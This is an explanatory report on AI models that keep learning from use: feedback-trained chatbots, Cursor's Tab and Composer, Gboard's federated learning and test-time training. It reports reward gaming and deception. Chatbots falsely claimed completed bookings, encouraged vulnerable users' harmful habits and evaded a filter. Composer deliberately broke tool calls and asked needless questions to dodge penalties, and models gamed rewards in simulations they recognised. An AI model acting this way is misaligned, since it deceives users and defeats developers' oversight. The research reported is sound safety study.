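About five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on its users' approval, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.

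In each round, the researchers collected conversations, treated the top sixteenth by rating as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model to produce more of the first and less of the second. They then collected new conversations with the retrained model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations covered four situations:

- A user tells a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling and wants approval for it.
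- A user asks for a booking, but the booking software returns an error that the user can't see.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The booking assistant learned to claim it had made bookings when it had not. The therapist encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling problem to take medication from work and sell it. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

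Williams and colleagues also varied the share of simulated users who rewarded a therapy chatbot for bad advice, since not all real users would. Notes on some simulated users described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

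The model also learned to tell users apart by less obvious clues. In another version, half of the users were vulnerable and differed from the rest only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to treat users who liked red differently from those who liked blue. In a third version, both groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

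These results show that interchangeable copies of a retrained model can treat users differently, depending on who each user seems to be. A rollback would still remove the fault for everyone. But the fault would be harder to find than GPT-4o's flattery, because 98% of users would have nothing to complain about and a random sample of 50 conversations would include only one vulnerable user on average.

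Standard tests did not help much either. Williams and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often did not change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

The researchers tried two safeguards. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into each round of training. Even at as much as 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They improved the benchmark scores, however, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the model safer than it was.

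In the second, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions the researchers tried was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model being trained from learning to lie about bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, which was harder for the filter to recognize as harmful.

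The experiment does not show how often such behaviour would arise in a real product. All the users were simulated, the booking software always failed, and users who took harmful advice had unrealistically good experiences afterwards. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers, which is plausible. They also expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separate adapter, because training could then fit that user's weaknesses more closely, but they did not test this.

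### Later tests on real users

Later studies found milder forms of the problem in working products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model to predict when a user would add a "Love" reaction to an answer, then using the prediction as a reward signal. In a live test of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts, giving the signal moderate weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and giving it more weight raised the rate by 28%. The version that gave it more weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

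*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on another commercial chatbot, offers a possible explanation. The chatbot's developers found that people tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-up can therefore learn to reward goodbyes and flattery instead of useful answers. Users also often left clarifying questions unrated and rated only the final answer, which trained the predictor to score long answers above clarifying questions. The developers concluded that such predictors were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, and now use them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

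*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single reaction. A developer could then see which behaviour a model was exploiting and penalize it. OpenAI similarly promised after the rollback to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The proposed method would help with answers that please users at first and disappoint them later, but not with bad advice that users remain happy with.

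### Which conversations the companies may use

Personal ChatGPT accounts, both free and paid, share conversations for training by default, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Many people may never change this setting, and turning it off affects only new conversations. OpenAI excludes Temporary Chats from training and lets parents manage the setting on linked teen accounts. Its coding agent, Codex, has a separate control for training on a user's full working environment, which the ChatGPT setting does not affect.

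Anthropic adopted a similar system in 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented it as a new choice for people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, including those who use Claude Code through these accounts. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose a setting to continue. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The policy supports her reading. A clause quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, lets Anthropic train on users' inputs and outputs "unless you opt out through your account settings". These terms do not cover the company's commercial customers.

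Anthropic keeps the data of users who agree to training for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who don't. It does not train on deleted conversations or incognito chats. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, even when a user opts out, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train its safety team's models, and material the user submits as feedback. Anthropic says elsewhere that clicking thumbs up or down stores the whole conversation.

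A user who opts out later can't take back what a model has already learned. Anthropic promises in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* to leave the user's stored chats out of future training runs, but the data remain in models it has already trained and in runs already under way. Users kept their control over training in a July 2026 revision, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

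Before training, Anthropic separates conversations from the user's ID and uses automated tools to remove or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI uses classifiers, models that sort content into categories, to reduce harmful material such as sexual content involving minors, according to its *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an update to ChatGPT. None of these safeguards is designed to catch flattery, so a conversation in which ChatGPT praises a weak business plan and the user gives a thumbs-up could pass through all of them.

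### How the review has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a launch even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of them was testers' judgement. In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an additional early phase. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

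OpenAI's published tests have since become more detailed. For GPT-5.5, the company took recent conversations with an older model, removed information that identified users, and had the new model write a new final answer to each. Software then labelled the new answers. This method tests a model on the kinds of requests people really make, though it can't show how users would have reacted to the new answers.

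OpenAI now tests longer exchanges with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. The August 2026 safety report gives results from these tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It lists separate scores for the May and June updates to the previous model, so OpenAI now publishes results for smaller updates too. The report has no section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for it without publishing the scores.

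The same report describes a decision that resembles the one in 2025. In deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the new GPT-5.6 Sol's answers broke OpenAI's safety policies, three times the June version's 3.3%. OpenAI released the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in undesirable answers on this subject in a trial with real users.

This time, OpenAI had better grounds for trusting the trial, because it checked for harmful answers as well as whether users liked the model. It also disclosed the worse result. But it published no figures from the trial, and a small trial could easily miss an increase in a rare kind of conversation. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after the launch and investigate why the two tests disagreed.

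## Cursor's coding models: a new shared version every few hours

Cursor, an AI code editor from the company Anysphere, has released new versions of its own models several times in a single day. By comparison, OpenAI took about five days to release and withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update. Two of Cursor's models, Tab and Composer, have learned from use through these rapid releases. Tab is a small, fast model that suggests a programmer's next change to the code. Composer is a much larger agent that carries out whole tasks, such as tracing a bug and fixing it in several files. Both are retrained centrally, but the cycle is too short for much of the review that OpenAI gave GPT-4o.

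### How Tab learns from accepted suggestions

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (reinforcement learning), Jain (2025) reports that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when a suggestion is worth showing. Cursor chose to train Tab itself to make fewer weak suggestions, rather than add a second model to filter them out.

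In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Training therefore favours a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, whose average reward is 0.15, and discourages one with a 10% chance, whose average reward is −0.15. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

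Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and were interrupted by fewer that they didn't want. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would again accept about 30, but they would reject 49 instead of 70.

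### Why the training needs fresh data

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning in which the model tries out actions partly at random. The calculation is correct only if the actions came from the version Cursor is currently training. Engineers call data from that version "on-policy".

Data from an older version can make a correction the wrong size. Suppose, for example, that a suggestion has a 20% chance of acceptance, so showing it earns an average reward of −0.05, and the current version shows it 40% of the time. To estimate how the average reward would change if that 40% rose, the method divides each shown suggestion's reward by 0.4 and averages over all cases. This gives the correct result, 0.4 × (−0.05) ÷ 0.4 = −0.05. If the data come from an older version that showed the suggestion 80% of the time, the result is 0.8 × (−0.05) ÷ 0.4 = −0.10, so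 the correction is twice as strong as it should be. Developers can adjust for the difference, but the adjustment becomes less reliable as the versions differ more. Old data also contain no reactions to suggestions that only the new version makes.

Each update therefore makes the existing data out of date, and Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more. According to Jain, each round of release and data collection takes between an hour and a half and two hours. As Behdin and colleagues point out, the need for fresh data comes from the chosen training method rather than from changes in programming itself.

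Careful testing before each release would slow the training. If each version had to pass a week of tests, Tab could take one training step a week instead of 84 or more. Jain does not describe any test that a new version of Tab must pass.

But Cursor could get fresh data without releasing each new version to everyone. It could give the newest version to 1% of users, who would still generate about 4 million requests a day, and keep the others on a version it had tested for longer. Each step would then take more time, because the method needs many user reactions.

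### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer learns from users only after a long period of ordinary training. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. Cursor trained it further on code and then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that learning from users has to come last because people will not use a bad model, so it would receive no feedback.

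The attraction of live training is that a developer can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than the programmer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), describe the following loop:

1. Cursor's software records how users react to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor turns these reactions into rewards.
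3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and looks for significant regressions, meaning tasks on which it has become worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts collecting reactions to it.

The loop takes about five hours. The new versions go to people who use Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model. Step 4 is a release gate, which Jain's account of Tab does not include.

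Moving a trillion weights around the world several times a day would be slow, so Cursor sends only the differences from the previous version. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that runs the model for Cursor's training, told Sequoia Capital that the receiving servers reconstruct the weights bit for bit and pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load them. So two instances of a checkpoint are interchangeable, apart from the usual randomness and small rounding differences between servers. Users have different versions only while Cursor is switching servers over or comparing two checkpoints.

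Live use gives a weaker training signal than simulation. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the attempts. A user's request yields a single attempt, so Cursor needs large batches of data to see any progress. Live training also exposes customers to the model's bad attempts, which in a simulation would only waste some computing time.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing groups of users. It reports that Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%. These are also the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, which matter because the changes are small. If 10% of answers drew a dissatisfied reply before, a 3.13% fall would bring the rate to 9.69%. By a standard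 calculation, Cursor would need roughly 150,000 answers in each group to detect that difference reliably. It probably has enough traffic for that. None of the three measures shows whether the code was correct or secure.

### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. An incorrectly formatted call does nothing. Cursor at first discarded examples with broken calls from the training data, and Composer learned to produce such calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward.

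Suppose a success scores 1 point, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a certain task. A real attempt then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so training makes real attempts less likely. Training doesn't include broken calls, so it doesn't make them less likely, and they become more common as real attempts become rarer.

Cursor fixed the fault by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call also loses 1 point, a real attempt at −0.4 is the better choice.

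Jackson and colleagues do not say how Cursor noticed the problem, how long it lasted or how many released versions had it. They do not credit the release gate or monitoring of the model in use with catching it. A test suite could easily have missed the problem because Composer broke its calls mainly on tasks it would usually have failed anyway, so its overall score might have fallen only slightly.

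### Questions instead of edits

The other fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification. This was harder to recognize because asking seemed polite. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid the lower reward for a bad edit by asking a question instead.

Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse choice, however many questions Composer had already asked. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the editing rate. They do not mention the release gate here, but some versions with the habit almost certainly passed it and reached users, since Composer learned the habit from live reactions.

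*Composer 2 Technical Report* describes tests that suggest how this could happen. One checks for overeager editing, where the model changes the code although the user only asked a question. A model that edits too little would do well on it. Another checks how the model handles ambiguous requests. That test might have revealed the habit, but Cursor has not disclosed whether the five-hour gate included it.

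A gate that compares each version only with the one before can also miss gradual change. If every new version makes 0.5% fewer edits than the last and the gate tolerates a 1% drop, every version passes. After 20 releases, or a little over four days, edits have fallen by almost 10%. A second comparison, with a fixed older version, would detect the decline at the third release. Jackson and colleagues mention only a comparison with the previous version.

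### What a gate of a few hours can include

Testing gets only part of the five hours, because Cursor must also collect data, train the model and release it in that time. But computers can run many tests at once, so even a short testing period can include many coding tasks. CursorBench, the main test suite, consists of tasks from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and its description is only 390 characters long. Cursor also has automated tests of code quality, how well the model follows instructions and how it responds to interruptions. To match real conditions, Cursor runs its tests on a fixed copy of the software that customers use.

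A cycle of a few hours leaves no time for prolonged use by people. In a talk about the first Composer, published by AI Engineer, a speaker from Cursor recalled that the team wanted a checkpoint its own developers would use every day to build the product. Finding out whether a checkpoint meets that standard takes days. People who use a model can also develop vague doubts about it, as OpenAI's testers did about GPT-4o, over problems that an automated suite can miss. A short check before release also can't reveal code that works today but causes trouble next month, and finding rare faults takes more test cases than a routine suite contains.

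A five-hour cycle also cannot include a test that takes the agent six hours. This limit may ease, because Cassano expects the cycle to lengthen as Composer takes on longer tasks. Most users currently react within an hour of an edit. When agents work alone for several hours, users will give feedback less often, but it will concern a finished piece of work. Cursor will also have more time for tests between releases.

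A gate is also less reliable if its questions appear in the training data. The technical report claimed that CursorBench avoided this problem completely because its tasks came from the company's own sessions. Later in 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that the training data for a newer model had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though Cursor could not tell how large it was. The company left the score out of its results, removed the data for future models and began a larger revision of the benchmark. It did not report the same mistake for Composer.

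### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it earns a higher score. Real users object when their work isn't done, so every attempt to game the reward in effect alerts the developers to a flaw they can fix.

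Cursor's experience with simulations supports part of this argument. Live training avoids simulated environments, and Cassano says the model can sometimes tell when it is in one and then tries tricks that earn more reward there. Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026, trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports Cursor's warning that such training had made reward gaming more likely. Cursor used AI monitoring tools to find the cases.

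The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues say themselves. In both of their examples it did not, because Cursor threw away the evidence of broken tool calls and did not penalize Composer for avoiding edits. Staff found the needless questions by watching the editing rate, while the reward kept encouraging them. Real users make cheating harder only if they notice it and the developer records their reaction, or if someone looks for it.

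Users may also approve of the fault, as many did with GPT-4o's flattery. Programmers are less likely to do so than people who want praise for a business plan, because a crash is an obvious failure. But a user who accepts working code with a hidden security hole gives the same feedback as one who accepts sound code.

Some feedback may be deliberately false. Transformer warns that bad actors could easily corrupt a model that updated after every piece of feedback. Cursor's large batches dilute any one person's influence. They offer less protection against a group that the model can recognize, since Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn harmful behaviour towards just 2% of its simulated users. Jackson and colleagues describe no defence against false feedback.

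A model that can recognize simulations is also a problem for the release gate, because it could behave better in tests than in use. Testing on a copy of the real product removes some of the clues, but the test still has no real user.

### Versions for organizations, and a larger shared model

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work. Jackson and colleagues think live training suits this well, because the data already come from the people who will use the model. A bank with its own programming conventions, for example, might benefit from its own version.

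With such versions, customers would no longer all use identical copies of Composer, and the work of testing would multiply. Most organizations also could not supply enough data for a new version every five hours. If one training step needs an hour of data from all users, an organization with a thousandth of the traffic would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to collect as much. Cursor has not announced how it would divide the learning between a shared model and the special versions.

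Cursor later offered a larger shared model, Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, had announced in April 2026 that it planned to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* later reported the acquisition of Anysphere, Cursor's developer. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of how developers work with agents. This is central retraining on interaction data at a much larger scale, but the model's announcement doesn't mention releasing new versions every few hours.

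Cursor said it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size. The model menu on its home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, has since listed Grok but not Composer. The menu is weak evidence of which models still learn from users, and Cursor has published no newer figures on the five-hour loop.

### The daily-updated model in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* described a model that never finishes training. In the scenario's January 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain gives its model Agent-2 new weights every day, training each version on data that the previous day's version produced. The forecasters called their picture of 2027 roughly their median guess and thought events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower.

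Tab was already on a faster schedule than the scenario described in September 2025, 16 months before the scenario's date. Composer followed in March 2026 with up to four or five versions a day. The passage has held up well as a forecast that a company could keep retraining one shared model and replace it at least daily.

Agent-2 and Composer differ in where their data come from. Agent-2 learns mainly from a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks, along with synthetic data and recordings of paid workers. It has no public users to learn from because OpenBrain keeps it inside the company. Its training is more like Composer's simulated training, continued without an end date, than like the live loop. In Composer's simulated training, too, each new version produces the data for the next, and a training step takes only 5 to 15 minutes.

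The scenario also gives frequent training a much larger role than it has at Cursor. Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. Composer's live training improved user reactions by a few percent, and Dzhulgakov called it the cherry on top of the earlier training. OpenAI announced updates to the general model in ChatGPT in May, June and August 2026, far less often than daily. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any laboratory updates an unreleased model daily, since a company could do so without telling the public, as OpenBrain does in the scenario.

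A faulty version of Composer can reach paying customers within hours, and their complaints can help Cursor find the fault. Because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret, a faulty version would reach only the company's own researchers, who use the model to build its successors. The scenario's account of January 2027 includes a safety team that studies whether Agent-2 could escape and copy itself, but no test that each day's weights must pass before the researchers use them.

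## Google's phone keyboard: training on the device, one shared model

OpenAI and Cursor train on records of use that they collect on their own servers. Google developed a way to train models for Gboard, its phone keyboard, on people's phones, so that their typing stays there. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named this method federated learning. Each phone briefly trains its own copy of a model, as with in-place learning. Google then merges the results into one checkpoint for everyone, as with central retraining.

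Google trains Gboard's models on the phone mainly for privacy, since people type passwords and private messages on a keyboard. The models, which suggest the next word, correct typing errors and complete phrases, are also small enough for a phone to train.

### One round of training

Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, describe Google's system, which trains a model in rounds:

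1. Phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as Wi-Fi contact Google's server, which picks a few hundred of them.
2. Each chosen phone downloads the current shared model and instructions for training it.
3. The phone takes some training steps on text that the keyboard has stored.
4. The phone sends back the changes in the weights and keeps the text.
5. The server averages the changes and applies the result to the shared model.

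The server typically invites 30% more phones than it needs, because some drop out and others are slow. For the next-word model, a round took two to three minutes. After thousands of rounds, engineers test the finished checkpoint and release it to users' phones.

### The averaging formula

McMahan and colleagues give more influence to phones with more data. If K phones take part in a round, the new shared weights are

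w(new) = w(old) + (n₁/n) × Δ₁ + (n₂/n) × Δ₂ + … + (n_K/n) × Δ_K

where Δ₁ is the change that the first phone made to the weights, n₁ is its number of training examples, and n is the total number of examples on all K phones.

Suppose the model has a single weight of 0.50 and three phones take part:

| Phone | Sentences | Change in the weight | Share of the data | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
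| A | 100 | +0.30 | 10% | +0.03 |
| B | 300 | +0.10 | 30% | +0.03 |
| C | 600 | −0.05 | 60% | −0.03 |

The contributions add up to +0.03, so the new shared weight is 0.53. An equal average, like the one Hinton describes, would have raised it to about 0.62.

As with Hinton's copies, the result matches central training if each phone takes only one step. Phones usually take several steps before sending back their results. This makes the match inexact, but training needs 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication, according to McMahan and colleagues.

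Averaging separately trained networks can also fail. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognize handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 images. When the two networks started from different random weights, the network made by averaging their trained weights performed badly. When they started from the same weights, the averaged network did better on the full set of images than either network alone. Federated learning meets this condition because every phone in a round starts from the same shared model.

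### How well the first next-word model worked

In *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*, Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018) trained a model with 1.4 million weights and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Between 100 and 500 phones contributed to each training round. After 3,000 rounds, which took four or five days, the model had learned from 600 million sentences on 1.5 million phones.

The researchers compared the phone-trained network with Gboard's existing system, which relied on counts of short word sequences, and with an identical network trained on Google's servers. The server-trained network learned from about 7.5 billion sentences from users who had agreed to share snippets of their typing.

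| Measure | Word-sequence counts | Server-trained network | Federated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top suggestion correct, on text stored on phones | 12.5% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Top suggestion correct, in live use | 5.24% | 5.76% | 5.82% |
| Suggestions that users clicked | 2.13% | 2.36% | 2.35% |

Both networks clearly beat the old system, and users clicked their suggestions about 10% more often. The two performed nearly equally in live use. The federated network had better data, because phones stored text from all kinds of apps, while the server had only short snippets from Google's own apps. Hard and colleagues also used somewhat different training methods for the two. Their results therefore don't isolate the effect of training on phones, but they do show that Google could leave the text on phones without making the keyboard worse.

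### Secure aggregation

Keeping text on the phone doesn't fully protect it, because the weight changes can reveal what someone typed. In some simple models, training changes only the weights that belong to words in the text, so the changed weights show which words were typed. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked Gboard's next-word model and recovered typed words with high accuracy. They could also reconstruct their order, and adding noise on the phone did not stop the attack.

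Secure aggregation lets the server calculate the sum of the phones' changes without seeing any single phone's change. Each phone hides its number behind random masks that cancel out in the total. In the example above, each phone first multiplies its change by its number of sentences, which gives +30 for A, +30 for B and −30 for C. Each pair of phones then agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 70, A and C choose 20, and B and C choose 55, the phones send:

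- **A:** 30 + 70 + 20 = 120
- **B:** 30 − 70 + 55 = 15
- **C:** −30 − 20 − 55 = −105

The server adds these numbers and gets 30. Dividing by the 1,000 sentences gives +0.03, as before. The real protocol uses a much larger range of random numbers and has extra steps to cope with phones that drop out.

According to Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, this protection works only if the server and enough of the phones follow the protocol. It also slows training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, used it for only two of the more than twenty language models they released. For models trained without it, Google relied on access controls and on a server that did the averaging in memory and kept no record of individual changes.

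*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a newer version that needs only one message from each phone. Google is using this version to collect statistics on how well Android's safety features work, but Gascón and Raykova do not describe using it to train Gboard.

### Limiting what one person can teach the model

Even if the server never sees any single phone's changes, the finished model could memorize a phrase that only one person typed. Google guards against this with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much leaving out one person's data could change the model's likely weights.

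To achieve this, Xu and colleagues capped the size of each phone's change, gave all phones equal influence in the average and added random noise to the total. With a cap of 0.20 in the example, phone A's change shrinks from +0.30 to +0.20. The three phones' changes then add up to +0.25, for an average of about +0.08.

The noise is typically seven times the cap, or 1.4 here, which is much larger than a total of 0.25. But 6,500 similar phones would produce a total of about 540, and noise of 1.4 would hardly matter. Noise is a bigger problem in a real model, where the cap applies to the combined changes in millions of weights. Xu and colleagues therefore used at least 6,500 phones per round instead of a few hundred.

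The privacy protection did little harm to performance in live tests. The German next-word model was 12.5% more accurate than the old word-sequence system. In US English, where the previous model was a neural network trained without differential privacy, accuracy rose by 0.11% and users picked suggestions 0.39% less often. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, all of Gboard's released language models that learned from user data used both federated learning and differential privacy.

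### What reviewers can test

Gboard has a release gate that is less rushed than Cursor's. Before any phone receives a training task, the code must pass peer review and a set of tests in simulation. The model shows no suggestions during training, so users don't experience its early mistakes. During this time, phones can measure the model's accuracy on text it hasn't trained on. After training, engineers compare the model with the current one in a live A/B test before releasing it widely.

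Reviewers can therefore test the combined model as thoroughly as any centrally trained one, but they can't inspect what it learned from each phone. Bonawitz and colleagues note that engineers can't look at individual training examples, so they have to develop their models with substitutes, such as text from Wikipedia.

This matters most when a test finds a fault. Suppose a new model suggests an insult after a common first name. Engineers could probably find out when this began by examining the checkpoint from each round, but they could not look up the sentences that caused it. When Composer learned to make broken tool calls, Cursor could correct the training data. Gboard's engineers would have to write a filter, send it to the phones and judge it by its effect on the next model, without seeing the text it removed.

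Differential privacy makes tracing even harder because it is designed to make any one person's influence undetectable. It also limits the damage that one phone can do. Google checks that phones and apps are genuine, but Bonawitz and colleagues leave open how to stop large groups of real phones from steering the model. A bad contribution that survives averaging and testing can reach every user.

Google uses a large language model to write imitation phone messages, which its engineers can read. Gboard's small models train on these messages before they train on users' typing. Xu and Zhang report that this first stage gave 22.8% better next-word accuracy than starting with ordinary web text. Training on real typing still improved the models significantly afterwards, so Google continues to depend on text that nobody can review.

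### Why the phones remain interchangeable

After a phone reports its changes, the training software clears its temporary resources, which would include the copy it just trained. The keyboard keeps using the last released checkpoint until Google sends a new one. Each phone in a round therefore creates a fork that lasts only minutes and is never used to suggest words.

Google had considered keeping these forks. McMahan and Ramage (2017) wrote in *Federated Learning*, their announcement of the method, that the improved model on a phone could also be used immediately to personalize the keyboard. The models on different phones would then have diverged with use, and Google's A/B test of the shared model would not have covered the versions people were typing with. The system that Bonawitz and colleagues described two years later did not personalize the keyboard this way.

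According to Hard and colleagues, Gboard also personalized suggestions by supplementing its old word-sequence system with small models based on each user's typing history, contacts and email. After "Dinner with", one phone might suggest Priya and another Tom, even though both had the same shared model. Like a chatbot's memory, these personal models were separate from the shared model, and its tests did not cover them.

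### Google moves the training back to its servers

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Google system in which phones upload encrypted training data to servers, which do the training instead of the phones. The servers have trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer where a program can process data that the computer's operator can't read.

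Before uploading, a phone checks a public log that lists the programs allowed to use its data. A separate key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs, and the keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days. Training happens inside the sealed area, and only checkpoints with noise already added leave it. Google still calls this federated learning, under a 2024 definition based on people's control over their data rather than on where the training happens.

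The new system reaches more people because each phone does much less work. When Google trained a Japanese model the old way, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed in 38 days. Phones that were often available, or available at unpopular times, were more likely to take part. With the new system, Google collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it.

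Google tested a new English model live, with 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and the share of words that people corrected were about the same as with the existing model. But training took three weeks instead of two months, and the limit on what the model could reveal about any one person was three times stricter.

All users still receive the same model, but outsiders can now check more of the process. Under the old system, people could inspect the software on their phones with considerable effort, but they couldn't verify what Google's servers did. Now anyone can read the published training program and check how it adds noise. Google's engineers still can't read the text, so a bad suggestion is as hard to trace to its source as before.

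The privacy guarantee also depends on the hardware, and Gascón and Raykova warn that researchers regularly find new ways to extract information from such sealed areas. Daly and colleagues have so far trained models with up to 10 million weights. Composer 2 started from a model about 100,000 times larger. The new system would probably need graphics processors and faster links between its servers to train a model close to that size.

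## Language models that change their own weights in use

Some experimental language models use their changed weights immediately, unlike the phones that train Gboard's models. The designs differ mainly in how long a change lasts. In test-time training, it lasts for one puzzle or document, and then the software restores the original weights. Other designs keep the change, so the model begins its next task with different weights.

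### Training on a single puzzle

Test-time training sets up a small training problem for each input the model receives. This prepares the model for that input alone, whereas a frozen model has to be prepared in advance for every input it might receive. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, trace the idea to a statistical method from the 1970s that fitted a new model for each case, using the past examples most similar to it.

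In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied the method to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids that follow an unstated rule, plus one new grid to transform by the same rule. A few pairs are too little to train on, so the software makes more:

1. It rotates, flips and resizes the example pairs to produce variants of the puzzle.
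2. It trains an adapter on the variants.
3. The model answers the puzzle with the adapter attached.
4. The software resets the model before the next puzzle.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues later tried this on eight puzzles in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), using a small Llama model with about a billion weights. The model solved none of the puzzles from the examples alone and all of them after training with the best hand-picked settings. This comparison overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model could solve with such training. Each puzzle took between half a minute and a few minutes on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

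Nobody checks the adapter before the model uses it. But a bad adapter spoils only one answer, because the reset removes it. The reset also makes all instances identical again.

### Reading a long document into the weights

Tandon and colleagues use test-time training for long documents instead of puzzles. A standard language model relates each new token to all the earlier ones, a mechanism called full attention, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. A cheaper model looks back at only the last 8,000 tokens, say, and loses everything before them. Tandon and colleagues keep this short window and store the older text in the weights:

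1. The model reads 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it.
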